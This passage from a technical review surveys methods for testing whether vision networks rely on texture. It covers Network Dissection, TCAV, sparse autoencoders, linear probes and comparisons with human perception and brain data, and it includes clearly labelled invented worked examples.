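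A tester could generate thousands of these textures, run the classifier on them and examine those that produce confident answers. The tester could also move gradually from one texture to another and find where the answer changes. Lin and colleagues found that moving through their generator's space gave uniform textures all the way, while blending the statistics of Portilla and Simoncelli or Gatys and colleagues sometimes gave a blotchy mixture. The generator is therefore useful for finding in-between patterns, though the halfway point between stripes and knitting may not be a striped knit.

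The generator can't exactly reproduce some real textures, including some it trained on, so Lin and colleagues had to search for the closest approximations. It probably also covers broad patterns poorly, because the training collection excluded them.

*Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) also trains a model on unlabelled texture images, but this model learns which statistics to measure, so a tester doesn't have to choose them by hand. One network calculates the statistics of an example, and another uses them to turn noise into a new image of the same texture. The result still depends on which textures the networks were trained on.

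### When copies mislead

Gram-matrix synthesis depends heavily on the network that supplies the features. Gatys and colleagues got good results with VGG-19, but a network similar to AlexNet matched the textures less well and left a visible grid. VGG-19 with random weights failed completely. However, DuTell and colleagues found that a single layer of random filters worked well, so training is not always necessary, and the network's design evidently matters too.

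Copies made to match VGG-19's deep layers can also preserve parts of objects. A copy of an alligator patch might contain several recognisable eyes, scattered about. The tester should have people mark such copies, and repeat the test with copies that match only the shallower layers. If the network classifies the copies as "alligator" only when they match the deeper layers too, it may be using parts or a coarser texture.

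A network may respond differently to a photograph and a copy that are hard for people to tell apart. In their comparison of a CNN with three vision transformers, de Paolis and colleagues made copies of DTD photographs using the methods of Portilla and Simoncelli and of Gatys and colleagues. They briefly showed 51 people three grey images at a time and asked which was the odd one out. People found it hard to distinguish the photographs from either kind of copy.

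The team then checked whether photographs that were close neighbours in a network's hidden layers had copies that were close neighbours too. On a scale where 1 means that one set of neighbours fully predicts the other, CLIP scored at least 0.9 for both kinds of copy, and the other two transformers showed a similar pattern. VGG-19 scored about 0.1, even though one kind of copy was synthesised using its features.

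Part of this difference may come from the measurement. De Paolis and colleagues averaged the transformers' features over all positions. If they did not do the same for VGG-19, moving a texture's elements would have changed VGG-19's features even when the Gram matrices were identical. They also tested only one CNN. Still, a CNN may not treat copies and original patches alike, so a tester who uses copies should always run the original patches too.

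To report a result about an unnamed texture, the tester needs some way to describe it. TAV only requires images in groups, so the tester can number each group and publish example images instead of giving it a name that may not fit. People should check the groups, especially any based on similar Gram matrices. The tester can then add "alligator skin, group 3" to the collection as a new row, recalculate the scores and see which associations change.

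## Finding texture features in the hidden layers

A network can detect a texture without showing it in its answer. If it detects the scales on a fish but classifies the fish by its outline, a test of the final answer may not reveal that it detected the scales. A tester can look for a response to the scales in the hidden layers instead. In a CNN, each filter in these layers (called a unit in this research) produces one number at each position, its activation.

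Some methods start with a named texture and search the layers for it, so they need a labelled collection of textures. Others find features in the network first and name them afterwards, so they may find textures that no collection contains.

### Matching units to labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compare each unit's strongest activations with labelled regions of pictures. Their collection, Broden, merges several datasets and has 1,197 labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, colours and textures. All 47 texture labels come from DTD. For each unit, the method has four steps:

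1. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of its picture and mark the area above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked area *M* with the area *L* that has a given label, adding up over the pictures.

The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

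$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

A unit's score for a label is 1 if the area it marks matches the labelled area exactly and 0 if the two areas never overlap. The score includes only pictures with a label of the same kind, so texture scores depend only on DTD photographs. The unit takes the name of its highest-scoring label if that score is above 0.04.

That cut-off is very low. A DTD label covers the whole photograph. Suppose all the photographs are the same size, and a unit marks 10% of the area of the 120 striped photographs and 1% of the area of DTD's other 5,520. Measured in photographs, the overlap is 12 and the union is 120 + 55.2 = 175.2, which gives a score of 0.07. The unit counts as a stripe detector, although 82% of the area it marks is in photographs with other labels.

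Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found that units identified by Network Dissection as object detectors in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet missed many examples of their object (a low hit rate) and responded to many other things (a high false-alarm rate). Network Dissection uses the same score to label texture units, so a tester should report both rates for them too.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) counted texture units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They included only units for which people could describe the image patches that activated them most, then asked raters whether Network Dissection's label fitted those patches.

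| Layer | All units | Units people could describe | Texture units | Texture units whose label raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 19 | 26% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 53 | 58% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 64 | 42% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 72 | 54% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 23 | 39% |

Texture units make up 17% to 21% of each of the first four layers and 9% of the fifth. But raters accepted Network Dissection's label for only about 111 of the 231 texture units. They accepted descriptions written by people for 68% to 96% of these units, depending on the layer. Most of the units therefore respond to something people can describe, but Network Dissection's label for it is often wrong.

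The vocabulary is one likely reason. MIT CSAIL, where the method was developed, has published a list of units for the first layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Only 13 of the 96 units pass the cut-off, and six of those have texture labels (five "veined" and one "frilly"). Units this early in a network have small receptive fields and usually respond to simple edges or colours, so "veined" may be the closest label in the vocabulary for thin lines. The method also labelled one unit in the scene network's fourth layer "chequered" where people saw windows.

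Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score poorly if it matches a concept missing from Broden. The table therefore counts only units that respond to DTD's textures, and the network may have other texture units.

The method also examines one unit at a time, so it could miss a texture that a network represents with several units, none of which scores well alone. Single units are still more meaningful than random mixtures of them. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the 256 activations of the last convolutional layer, replacing each with a mixture of all of them, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, even though the rotation loses no information.

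### A direction for stripes

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) look for a combination of units instead, using a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). A layer's activations for one picture form a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. The tester collects striped photographs and random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of points. The direction for "striped" is the vector *v* that is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the striped side.

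The next step is to measure how a small move in that direction affects the score for zebra. Let *f*(*x*) be the layer's activations for photograph *x*, and let *h* be the zebra score, before softmax, that the rest of the network computes from them. The sensitivity is

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\frac{h(f(x)+\epsilon v)-h(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(f(x))\cdot v$$

For a layer with only two units, suppose the gradient ∇*h* is (2, −1) and *v* is (0.8, 0.6). Then *S* = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, so a step of 0.01 towards "striped" raises the zebra score by about 0.01.

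The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive, so it measures how consistently stripes raise the zebra score, not by how much. If *S* is positive for 90 out of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.90, whether the increases are large or small.

Any two sets of pictures produce some direction, even if both are random. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues guard against meaningless results by refitting the direction many times, typically 500, against different random photographs. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value expected if the direction raises and lowers the class score equally often.

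With 500 runs, this test can detect very small differences. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average is 4.5 standard errors above 0.5. That difference is highly significant, but it is little evidence that the texture matters. A tester can add a stricter check by fitting directions to separate sets of random photographs, as if each set were a concept, and counting how often their scores are as far from 0.5 as the score for "striped".

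Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues tested GoogLeNet and Inception-v3 with striped, dotted and zigzagged textures. "Striped" was the most important of the three for recognizing zebras wherever the results were statistically significant. "Dotted" also had a high score for zebras in one of GoogLeNet's middle layers, but that score was not significant.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also tests TCAV on networks whose behaviour could be verified. The networks were trained on pictures with captions written on them, such as "cab", and some of the captions were wrong. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed which ones had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test.

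The zebra result still depends on the striped photographs. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the popular software library Captum, takes its 120 striped, 120 zigzagged and 120 dotted images from DTD. ResNet-50 classifies 38% of DTD's striped photographs as zebras, and some of them may show zebras. If so, the "striped" direction could partly represent the animal. Removing every photograph of an animal and refitting the direction would show how much this matters.

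Filling a gap in the collection is easier with TCAV than with Network Dissection, because TCAV needs no outlined regions and sometimes works with few pictures. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept in one experiment. A tester could therefore fit a direction to an unnamed group of alligator-skin patches, but would first have to suspect that the group matters.

### Images made to excite a unit

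A tester can find out what a unit responds to, without any labels, by making an image that activates it as strongly as possible. The tester gradually adjusts random noise, as in texture synthesis, but aims to raise the unit's activation instead of matching a set of statistics. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues made such images to check their directions, and the one for "knitted" contained knit-like patterns.

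Activation maximisation can make almost any unit look like a texture unit. If the tester maximises a unit's average activation over all positions, the best image repeats the pattern the unit responds to everywhere, so the image for an eye-detecting unit would be filled with eyes. Maximising the activation at a single position avoids this.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) also points out that such images can be unrealistic or misleading. Even a convincing image doesn't show whether the unit affects the network's answer.

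### Rewriting activations as a few features

Another difficulty is that one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one input. Stevens and colleagues apply it to vision transformers, where *x* is the list of activations for one patch of the picture:

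$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The *W* terms are tables of learned weights and the *b* terms are learned offsets. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The first equation calculates how strongly each feature is active, and the second uses these strengths to approximate the original activations. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction that one feature adds to the activations.

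Training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

where the first term penalises inaccurate copies and the second penalises active features. A larger *λ* gives fewer active features and a worse copy. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the *k* strongest features.

Suppose a patch has just two activations, (3, 2), where the first represents scales and the second green. (A real autoencoder has many more features than activations. The one in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, has 8,192 features for 768 activations.) With *λ* = 1 and no offsets, the scales feature *f* should minimise (3 − *f*)² + *f*, which gives 2.5. By the same reasoning, the green feature is 1.5. The copy is therefore (2.5, 1.5), with an error of (0.5, 0.5).

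After training the autoencoder, the tester looks at the patches that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature. This requires no texture labels, but the autoencoder can learn only from textures in its training pictures.

### Feathers, sand and texture boundaries

Stevens and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on layer 11 of a CLIP vision transformer, using ImageNet photographs. One feature responded to blue feathers. When they suppressed it in a photograph of a blue jay, a bird classifier that used CLIP's activations changed its prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue feathers.

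They did the same with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. A classifier labelled each part of a scene. After they suppressed a "sand" feature, the classifier labelled the sandy areas as "earth, ground" or "water" and hardly changed its other labels.

These features affect the classifier's answer, but neither experiment isolates texture. The feather feature may respond mainly to blue, and sand has a typical colour as well as a grain. Both results are single examples that the team found by exploring features by hand, not averages over many photographs.

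Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating texture in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They extracted 32,000 features from DINOv2's output, with an average of eight active per patch, and studied the 100 most useful for estimating distance. They altered pictures by blurring shadows, smoothing surfaces while keeping edges, and filtering out broad variation, then recorded how each feature's activation changed. One group of features responded to abrupt changes in fine detail or texture. These features respond to boundaries between textures and help estimate distance, so the result doesn't show that a classifier uses them to recognise objects.

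Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained autoencoders on each of DINOv2's 40 layers, using the single list of activations that summarises the whole picture. Of the 491,520 features, 479 almost perfectly matched a WordNet group of classes, such as whales, or sharks and rays. Only six of the same number of random vectors did, so the features are clearly not arbitrary. But the activations don't record where in the picture anything appears, so it is hard to tell whether the shark feature responds to skin, fins or water.

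A meaningful feature may also have little effect by itself. The network may represent the same information with several features, or it may not need that information.

### Testing whether a feature is about texture

Suppose an autoencoder has a feature whose strongest patches all show scaly reptile skin. It could respond to the scales, but also to the colour green, to eyes or to reptiles in general. Several alterations can help separate these possibilities:

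- Shuffle pieces of the picture. A texture feature should stay active if each piece contains several scales.
- Make synthetic copies that match the statistics of skin patches. A texture feature should respond to these too.
- Smooth the picture with a bilateral filter, which should weaken a feature that depends on fine texture.
- Remove the colour, which should have little effect.
- Show the same texture on other objects, such as handbags with a crocodile pattern, along with plain versions of those objects.

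The 6×6 grid that Burgert and colleagues used would cut through a vision transformer's 16-pixel patches. A 7×7 grid is better because it divides a 224-pixel picture into pieces 32 pixels wide, each containing exactly four patches. The seams then fall between patches, although later layers can still detect that neighbouring patches don't match.

Any alteration can weaken features simply because the picture looks unusual, so the tester should also measure other features. The table gives invented results for the scales feature and for 100 other features active on the same photographs. Each figure is the share of the original activation that remains.

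| Alteration | Scales feature | Average of the other features |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, 7×7 grid | 85% | 55% |
| Synthetic copies of skin | 70% | 20% |
| Smoothed | 25% | 75% |
| Greyscale | 90% | 80% |

Suppose the feature is also active on 60% of patches from crocodile-pattern handbags and 3% of patches from plain ones. Together, these results would be strong evidence that the feature responds to scales.

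Other results would suggest other explanations. A feature that stays active after shuffling but not after synthesis may respond to a small part, such as an eye, which can stay whole inside one piece. If shuffling weakens the feature but smoothing hardly affects it, the feature probably responds to longer contours. A feature that doesn't respond to handbags may represent reptiles. This is possible because a vision transformer passes information between patches, so the activations for a patch of skin can reflect the head elsewhere in the picture.

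### Testing whether the network uses it

To test whether a feature affects the answer, Stevens and colleagues remove it as follows:

1. Calculate the features *f*(*x*) and the copy *x̂*.
2. Store the error, *e* = *x* − *x̂*.
3. Change the chosen feature, for example by setting it to zero.
4. Rebuild the activations from the changed features.
5. Add the stored error back.
6. Run the rest of the network and compare its output with the original.

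Adding the error back keeps everything that the autoencoder failed to copy. The other features cancel out, so setting feature *j* to zero simply gives

$$x' = x - f_j(x)\,d_j$$

where *d<sub>j</sub>* is the feature's direction.

Removing any large enough vector could damage the network's answer, so the tester needs to compare against other removals of the same size. For each patch, the tester subtracts a vector of the same length in the direction of another feature active on that patch, and repeats this with many randomly chosen features. Random directions would be a weaker comparison, because the network may be insensitive to most of them.

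Results should be reported separately for each class, since an average over 1,000 classes could hide a large effect on a few reptiles. The American alligator and the sidewinder, a rattlesnake, are good choices because classifiers rely heavily on texture to recognize them. Burgert and colleagues also found unusually high texture reliance for the bath towel, which is a useful control because it has no scales. The figures below continue the invented example, and the last column gives the range that contains 95 of 100 comparison features.

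| Class | Original accuracy | Scales feature removed | Comparison feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American alligator | 84% | 66% | 80–84% |
| Sidewinder | 78% | 71% | 74–79% |
| Bath towel | 70% | 69% | 67–71% |

The alligator class drops 18 points when the scales feature is removed, far more than when a comparison feature is removed. The effect on sidewinders is smaller but still outside the range seen with comparison features, and bath towels are unaffected. The network therefore uses this feature to recognise alligators and, to a lesser extent, sidewinders.

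The tester should choose the classes in advance or repeat the test on new photographs, because about 50 of 1,000 classes would fall outside a 95% range by chance even if the feature had no special effect.

The tester can also amplify the feature. Doubling it has no effect where it is zero, as on most of a plain handbag, so the tester has to add a fixed amount there, such as the feature's average activation on alligator skin. Suppose the network then classifies 12% of plain handbags as "American alligator", compared with at most 1% after additions of equal size in other directions. The feature would then sometimes be strong enough to override the handbag's shape. Adding more than any real photograph produces could create activations that never occur in normal use, so the result would be weak evidence of how the network ordinarily behaves.

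### Features that change between runs

Retraining the autoencoder can give different features, even with the same network and pictures. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) measured this by changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values. For a common kind of autoencoder trained on DINOv2, the stability score was about 0.5, where 1 means both runs found the same directions.

The same study proposed a more stable design, in which every feature must be a weighted average of real activations. Fel and colleagues used this design for their 32,000 features. But *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that the reported stability came from giving every run the same starting features. With different starting features, the design had no advantage in its experiments. Another run might therefore not reproduce the group of texture-boundary features.

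Instability can also distort the removal test. In a second run of the invented example, the scales feature might split into one for large scales and one for small scales. Removing only the first could lower alligator accuracy by 8 points and removing only the second by 7, while removing both could lower it by 18. Features can also merge. If one feature covers both scales and wet surfaces, removing it would exaggerate the effect of scales.

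The tester should train several autoencoders from different starting values and look for features with similar directions that respond to the same pictures. If a texture is split across several features, the tester can remove them all together and compare the effect with that of removing other groups of the same size.

### Names guessed from a few pictures

Researchers can misname a feature if they look at only a handful of pictures. Stevens and colleagues looked for a "Brazil" feature in DINOv2 and found one that responded to their Brazilian pictures. But the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps, so they concluded that it didn't reliably detect Brazilian scenes.

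Where a feature activates can also mislead. Fel and colleagues found features that activate everywhere except on the object, but only when the object is present. A heatmap of such a feature for rabbits might highlight the grass around the animal, and a tester could easily name it "grass texture". When the team masked the rabbit, the activation disappeared, even though the background remained.

Looking only at the strongest activations also hides what activates the feature more weakly. The tester should sample patches with weak, medium and strong activations, then have people use the feature's proposed name to predict which new patches will activate it. Their hit and false-alarm rates would show how well the name fits.

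### What the autoencoder leaves out

The features don't capture everything in the original activations. The copies that Fel and colleagues made account for just over 88% of the variation in DINOv2's activations. A rare texture adds little to the total variation, so the autoencoder could miss it almost completely and still produce a good copy overall.

An autoencoder copies a model's activations imperfectly, and what it loses sometimes matters for classification. When Olson and colleagues trained classifiers on autoencoder features instead of the original activations, ResNet's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 78.3% on ImageNet and from 5.0% to 2.6% on ImageNet-A. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 83.2% to 83.8%.

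In the example with two activations, the error is (0.5, 0.5). Setting the scales feature to zero and adding the error back gives (0.5, 2), so one sixth of the scales signal remains. This happens because the penalty on active features keeps the scales feature at 2.5 instead of 3. Leaving the error out gives (0, 1.5), which removes all of the scales signal but also weakens the green signal.

The tester can find out which classes are affected by running the network on the autoencoder's copy with no features removed. If alligator accuracy fell from 84% to 60%, the copy would be missing something the network needs to recognise alligators. The tester could then subtract both the scales feature and the part of the error that lies along the scales direction. In the small example, this gives (0, 2), with green intact. In a real autoencoder, many directions overlap, so this would also remove some of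 the signal from similar textures.

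## Following texture information from layer to layer

A network's answer shows whether shape or texture determined the classification, but not which layers were responsible. Suppose a ResNet-50 classifies a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Its early layers may have discarded the information about the cat's outline, so that no change to the final layer could recover it. Or that information may still be present in the last hidden layer but get too little weight in the final layer, in which case retraining the final layer alone might change the answer.

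Researchers therefore measure shape and texture at each layer. Most of their methods only test what information can be decoded from a layer's activations, and the network may not use that information. To find out what it uses, researchers have to change the activations, for example by removing single features, and see whether the network's answer changes.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on one layer's activations:

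1. Freeze the network and run labelled pictures through it, such as cue-conflict pictures.
2. Store the chosen layer's activations, *h*, for each picture.
3. Train one probe to predict the shape class from *h* and another to predict the texture class.
4. Test both probes on new pictures.

The probe's probabilities are softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are its learned weights and offsets. The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier could identify the shape by itself, even from raw pixels.

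Probe accuracy often rises with depth because later layers make information about the picture easier to read with weighted sums. They can't add new information, since each layer computes its activations only from those of earlier layers.

The invented snake classifier shows why probes can't measure how much a classifier uses a cue. Suppose its last hidden layer has one unit for each texture and one for each shape. Probes would identify both cues perfectly, although the classifier follows texture in every conflict. If the weights from the shape units to the output were set to zero, shape would no longer affect the classifier's answers, but the probes would still get every picture right.

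### Shape in networks that answer by texture

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith trained probes on AlexNet and ResNet-50, using the 1,200 conflict pictures from Geirhos and colleagues. With 16 classes, random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

| | AlexNet, last convolutional layer | ResNet-50, before final pooling |
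|---|---|---|
| Shape probe's accuracy | 77.9% | 66.2% |
| Texture probe's accuracy | 65.6% | 80.9% |
| Network's own answers that match the shape | 19.3% | 15.7% |
| Network's own answers that match the texture | 32.1% | 44.9% |

Both networks encoded far more shape information than their classifications reflect. The gap is somewhat exaggerated because the probes were trained on cue-conflict images, while the networks were trained only on ordinary photographs.

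In AlexNet's last layers, shape became harder to decode and texture became easier. In ResNet-50, shape-decoding accuracy fell at the final pooling step, which averages each feature map over all positions. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the classification layers remove shape information.

The train-test split probably favours the shape probe. For each class, it held out one of ten shape photographs and one of three texture photographs. The sizes of the two sets (716 training pictures and about 483 test pictures) imply that a picture went into the test set if either or both of its source photographs were held out. About three quarters of the test pictures would then reuse a shape photograph from training with a different texture, while only about a sixth would reuse a texture photograph. The probe could classify the pictures with reused shape photographs correctly by recognising the photograph.

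Another test avoided this overlap and gave a very different result. It classified each conflict picture by its five nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer of a similar ResNet-50, leaving out neighbours made from the same photographs. The assigned class matched the picture's texture alone 60.5% of the time and its shape alone 4.3%. The overlap and the change of method may each explain part of the difference. Nearest neighbours depend on all the activations, so the strongest differences dominate, while a probe can pick out a weak shape signal and ignore the rest.

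The networks that Hermann and colleagues probed also had a weaker texture preference than usual, because of how the team cropped the training pictures. Standard ImageNet training cuts a random rectangle from each photograph, covering 8% to 100% of its area, and resizes it. A small crop can show an animal's fur without its outline, which makes shape a less reliable cue. Always cropping to the centre raised shape bias in all four networks the team compared, but lowered accuracy.

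| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Combining larger random crops with colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 62.2%, with 71.1% accuracy. The training images therefore have a large effect on whether the network relies on shape or texture. The team didn't probe these networks, so the experiment can't show which layers changed.

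### Estimating dimensions from pairs of pictures

In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how many of a layer's units encode shape and how many encode texture. They took photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection with outlined objects, and repainted each in the style of five DTD textures. This gave them pairs of images that share a shape (the same photograph in two styles) and pairs that share a texture (photographs of different kinds of object in the same style).

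A unit that responds to shape should have similar activations for two pictures with the same shape. For unit *i*, let *a* and *b* be its activations for the two pictures in a pair. Over many pairs, their correlation is

$$\rho_i = \frac{\text{Cov}(a,b)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(a)\,\text{Var}(b)}}$$

If the activations follow a bell curve, this gives a lower bound on the information they share:

$$\text{MI}(a,b) \ge -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho_i^2)$$

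A correlation of 0.8 means at least 0.74 bits, and a correlation of 0.2 at least 0.03 bits.

Islam and colleagues score each cue by adding up its correlations over all the units. A third, "residual" score covers everything else and is set to the number of units. Softmax then turns the three scores into shares of the layer.

With 2,048 units, applying softmax to the raw sums would give the residual nearly all of the share, so the team must have rescaled them, though the paper doesn't say how. If they divided the sums by the number of units, the residual score would be 1, and average correlations of 0.2 for shape and 0.6 for texture would give shares of 21% and 32%. Even if every shape correlation were zero, shape would still get 18%, because softmax never gives a share of zero.

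The shares are therefore useful for comparing layers and networks, but they don't measure how many units encode shape. The 9-pixel BagNet, which can't use an object's overall outline, still gets 276 "shape" dimensions out of 2,048, compared with 349 for ResNet-50. Islam and colleagues also caution that the absolute numbers depend on the baseline and the normalisation.

For ResNet-50, they compared training on ordinary ImageNet photographs with training on repainted ones.

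| Stage | Shape, ordinary training | Texture, ordinary training | Shape, repainted training | Texture, repainted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 12.5% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 14.1% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 14.8% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 17.7% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 23.3% |

Training on repainted pictures hardly changed the first three stages. In an AlexNet with ordinary training, shape's share rose from 17.0% in the first layer to 21.7% at the last pooling step. It then fell to 18.0% in the last hidden layer, while texture's share rose from 23.8% to 30.6%. The probes also showed shape weakening and texture strengthening near AlexNet's output.

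The team also measured 18 copies of ResNet-50 saved at different points during its 90 passes through the training pictures. In the network's last stage, texture's share started high and fell while shape's rose, and both changed faster when the network trained on repainted pictures. In the fourth stage, ordinary training raised shape's share only slightly.

In a separate test, a small module learned to draw the object's silhouette from the frozen network's last layer. The overlap between the drawn and true areas was 77.1% when the network had trained on ImageNet for 10 epochs, and 79.4% at the end of its training. But a module on a network with random weights scored 58.0%, so ImageNet training accounts for only part of the result.

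These measurements were made without changing the layers. Islam and colleagues did set groups of units to zero, but they tested the effect on a module that labels each pixel, not on the network's own answer. In the ordinary network, the module's score fell from 50.9% to 38.0% when they removed the 300 most shape-specific units, to 37.6% when they removed the 300 most texture-specific units, and to 40.0% when they removed 300 residual units. These scores are too similar to show that either shape or texture matters most, even to the module.

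Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Their finding that a network can answer by texture while its hidden layers still encode shape holds up, but their measurements are now less convincing. Kim and colleagues found that the conflict pictures don't cleanly separate shape from texture. The styles in the PASCAL pictures also change colour, so some "texture" units may respond to colour. Newer studies include vision transformers, compare networks with people, or intervene directly.

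### Comparing layers with people

Two studies from 2026 examined whether networks represent textures as people do. Both only read the layers.

In the April study of Gram matrices from 12 CNNs, de Paolis and colleagues examined five layers per network. The clusters generally matched DTD's human labels better in deeper layers. The team also compared each network's best layer with its Brain-Score, which rates how well a network predicts brain activity and behaviour during object recognition. The correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.03, and none was significant. With only 12 networks, a correlation must reach about 0.58 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

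In the July study, de Paolis and colleagues compared the CNN VGG-19 with the transformers CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT. iGPT learned to predict pictures pixel by pixel. Besides the copies made with the methods of Portilla and Simoncelli and of Gatys and colleagues, they turned each DTD photograph into a black-and-white pattern that matched the photograph in only one statistic of 2×2-pixel blocks.

Their similarity measure, information imbalance, checks whether two sets of activations have the same nearest neighbours. For each of *N* pictures, it finds the nearest neighbour *n*(*i*) in set *A* and looks up how that neighbour ranks by distance in set *B*:

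$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^B_{i,\,n(i)}$$

If the neighbours in *A* are unrelated to those in *B*, the average rank is about *N*/2 and the result is about 1. With 5,640 pictures and an average rank of 282, the result is 0.10. The team averaged the results for both directions and subtracted that average from 1, so higher values mean greater similarity. They report the best-matching layers.

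CLIP represented the photographs and the two more detailed kinds of copy very similarly, but the similarity between the black-and-white patterns and the rest was only about 0.35. VGG-19's similarity scores were low for every pair of picture types. When the team compared VGG-19 with the transformers on the same pictures, the similarity was about 0.75 for objects and 0.5 for DTD photographs.

The team then correlated people's accuracy in the odd-one-out test for each pair of picture types with the networks' information imbalance for that pair.

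| Network | Correlation with people | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.66 | 0.150 |
| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.003 |
| DINOv2 | 0.96 | 0.002 |
| iGPT | 0.94 | 0.006 |

The transformers came closer to people than VGG-19 did, but each correlation is based on only six pairs. Three of those pairs include the black-and-white patterns, which look very different from the other textures. A network could get a high correlation mostly by separating these patterns from everything else. A rough test that treats the correlations as independent gives *p* = 0.16 for the difference between 0.66 and 0.96.

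The team suggests that architecture explains the difference. But the study included only one CNN, so it can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training, and CLIP learned from captions rather than ImageNet's class labels. The team also converted the pictures to grey for people but not for the networks, so some of VGG-19's differences from people could come from colour.

The transformers did less well when tested with linear probes. Probes trained to name DTD's textures from photographs failed on the synthetic copies, even with CLIP. The two results are compatible. If copying shifts all the activations in the same direction, each picture keeps its neighbours, but the probe's fixed boundaries no longer separate the textures correctly.

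*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) addresses the related question of why networks predict brain responses so well, and attributes their alignment with human vision to shared texture-like representations. It notes that researchers have widely taken this alignment as evidence of shared object recognition, even though improving networks' accuracy doesn't reliably improve their predictions of brain responses.

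Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea earlier in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*. They recorded electrical brain activity from 57 people who saw 200 photographs, texture copies of them, and the objects without their backgrounds. They then used the activations of four CNNs and a vision transformer to predict which pictures would produce similar brain responses. Activations from the original photographs predicted responses to those photographs only slightly better than activations from the texture copies did. All five networks predicted brain responses best when people were looking at the texture copies.

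Loke and colleagues conclude that networks predict brain activity largely through a shared sensitivity to texture. However, they made the copies of the pictures by matching only VGG-19's first layer, whose filters cover 3×3 pixels, so the shared sensitivity could be mostly to colour, contrast and tiny edges. They also changed the pictures without directly altering the networks' activations, so the experiment doesn't show which information the networks use to classify objects.

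This is compatible with the April study, which found no link with Brain-Score, because a network could share the brain's sensitivity to fine detail without grouping textures by DTD's labels.

### Swapping phase and magnitude

Each wave in a picture's Fourier transform has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. In 1981, Oppenheim and Lim combined the magnitudes of one picture with the phases of another, and the result looked like the picture that supplied the phases.

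Yıldırım (2026), in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, made the same swap inside networks. Unlike a probe, this is a true intervention, because it changes a layer and records the network's own answer. For pictures *A* and *B* from different classes, the new activations are

$$\tilde{h}_A = |h_A|\,\phi(h_B)$$

where |*h<sub>A</sub>*| is the magnitude of *A*'s activations and *φ*(*h<sub>B</sub>*) is the phase of *B*'s. An ordinary activation is a single real number, so its only "phase" is its sign. To swap phases in the usual sense, Yıldırım applied a Fourier transform to whole feature maps or used a network with complex-valued activations.

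The experiment used 2,488 pairs of photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. After a swap in the last block, the predicted class matched that of the image that supplied the phase or sign 91% of the time in a vision transformer and 88% in ResNet-50. The figure was 76% in PRISM2D, a network with complex activations, and 75% in GFNet, which filters waves directly. The transformer's predictions tended to match the image that supplied the signs from the first block onward, while ResNet-50's did so only for swaps in its last few blocks.

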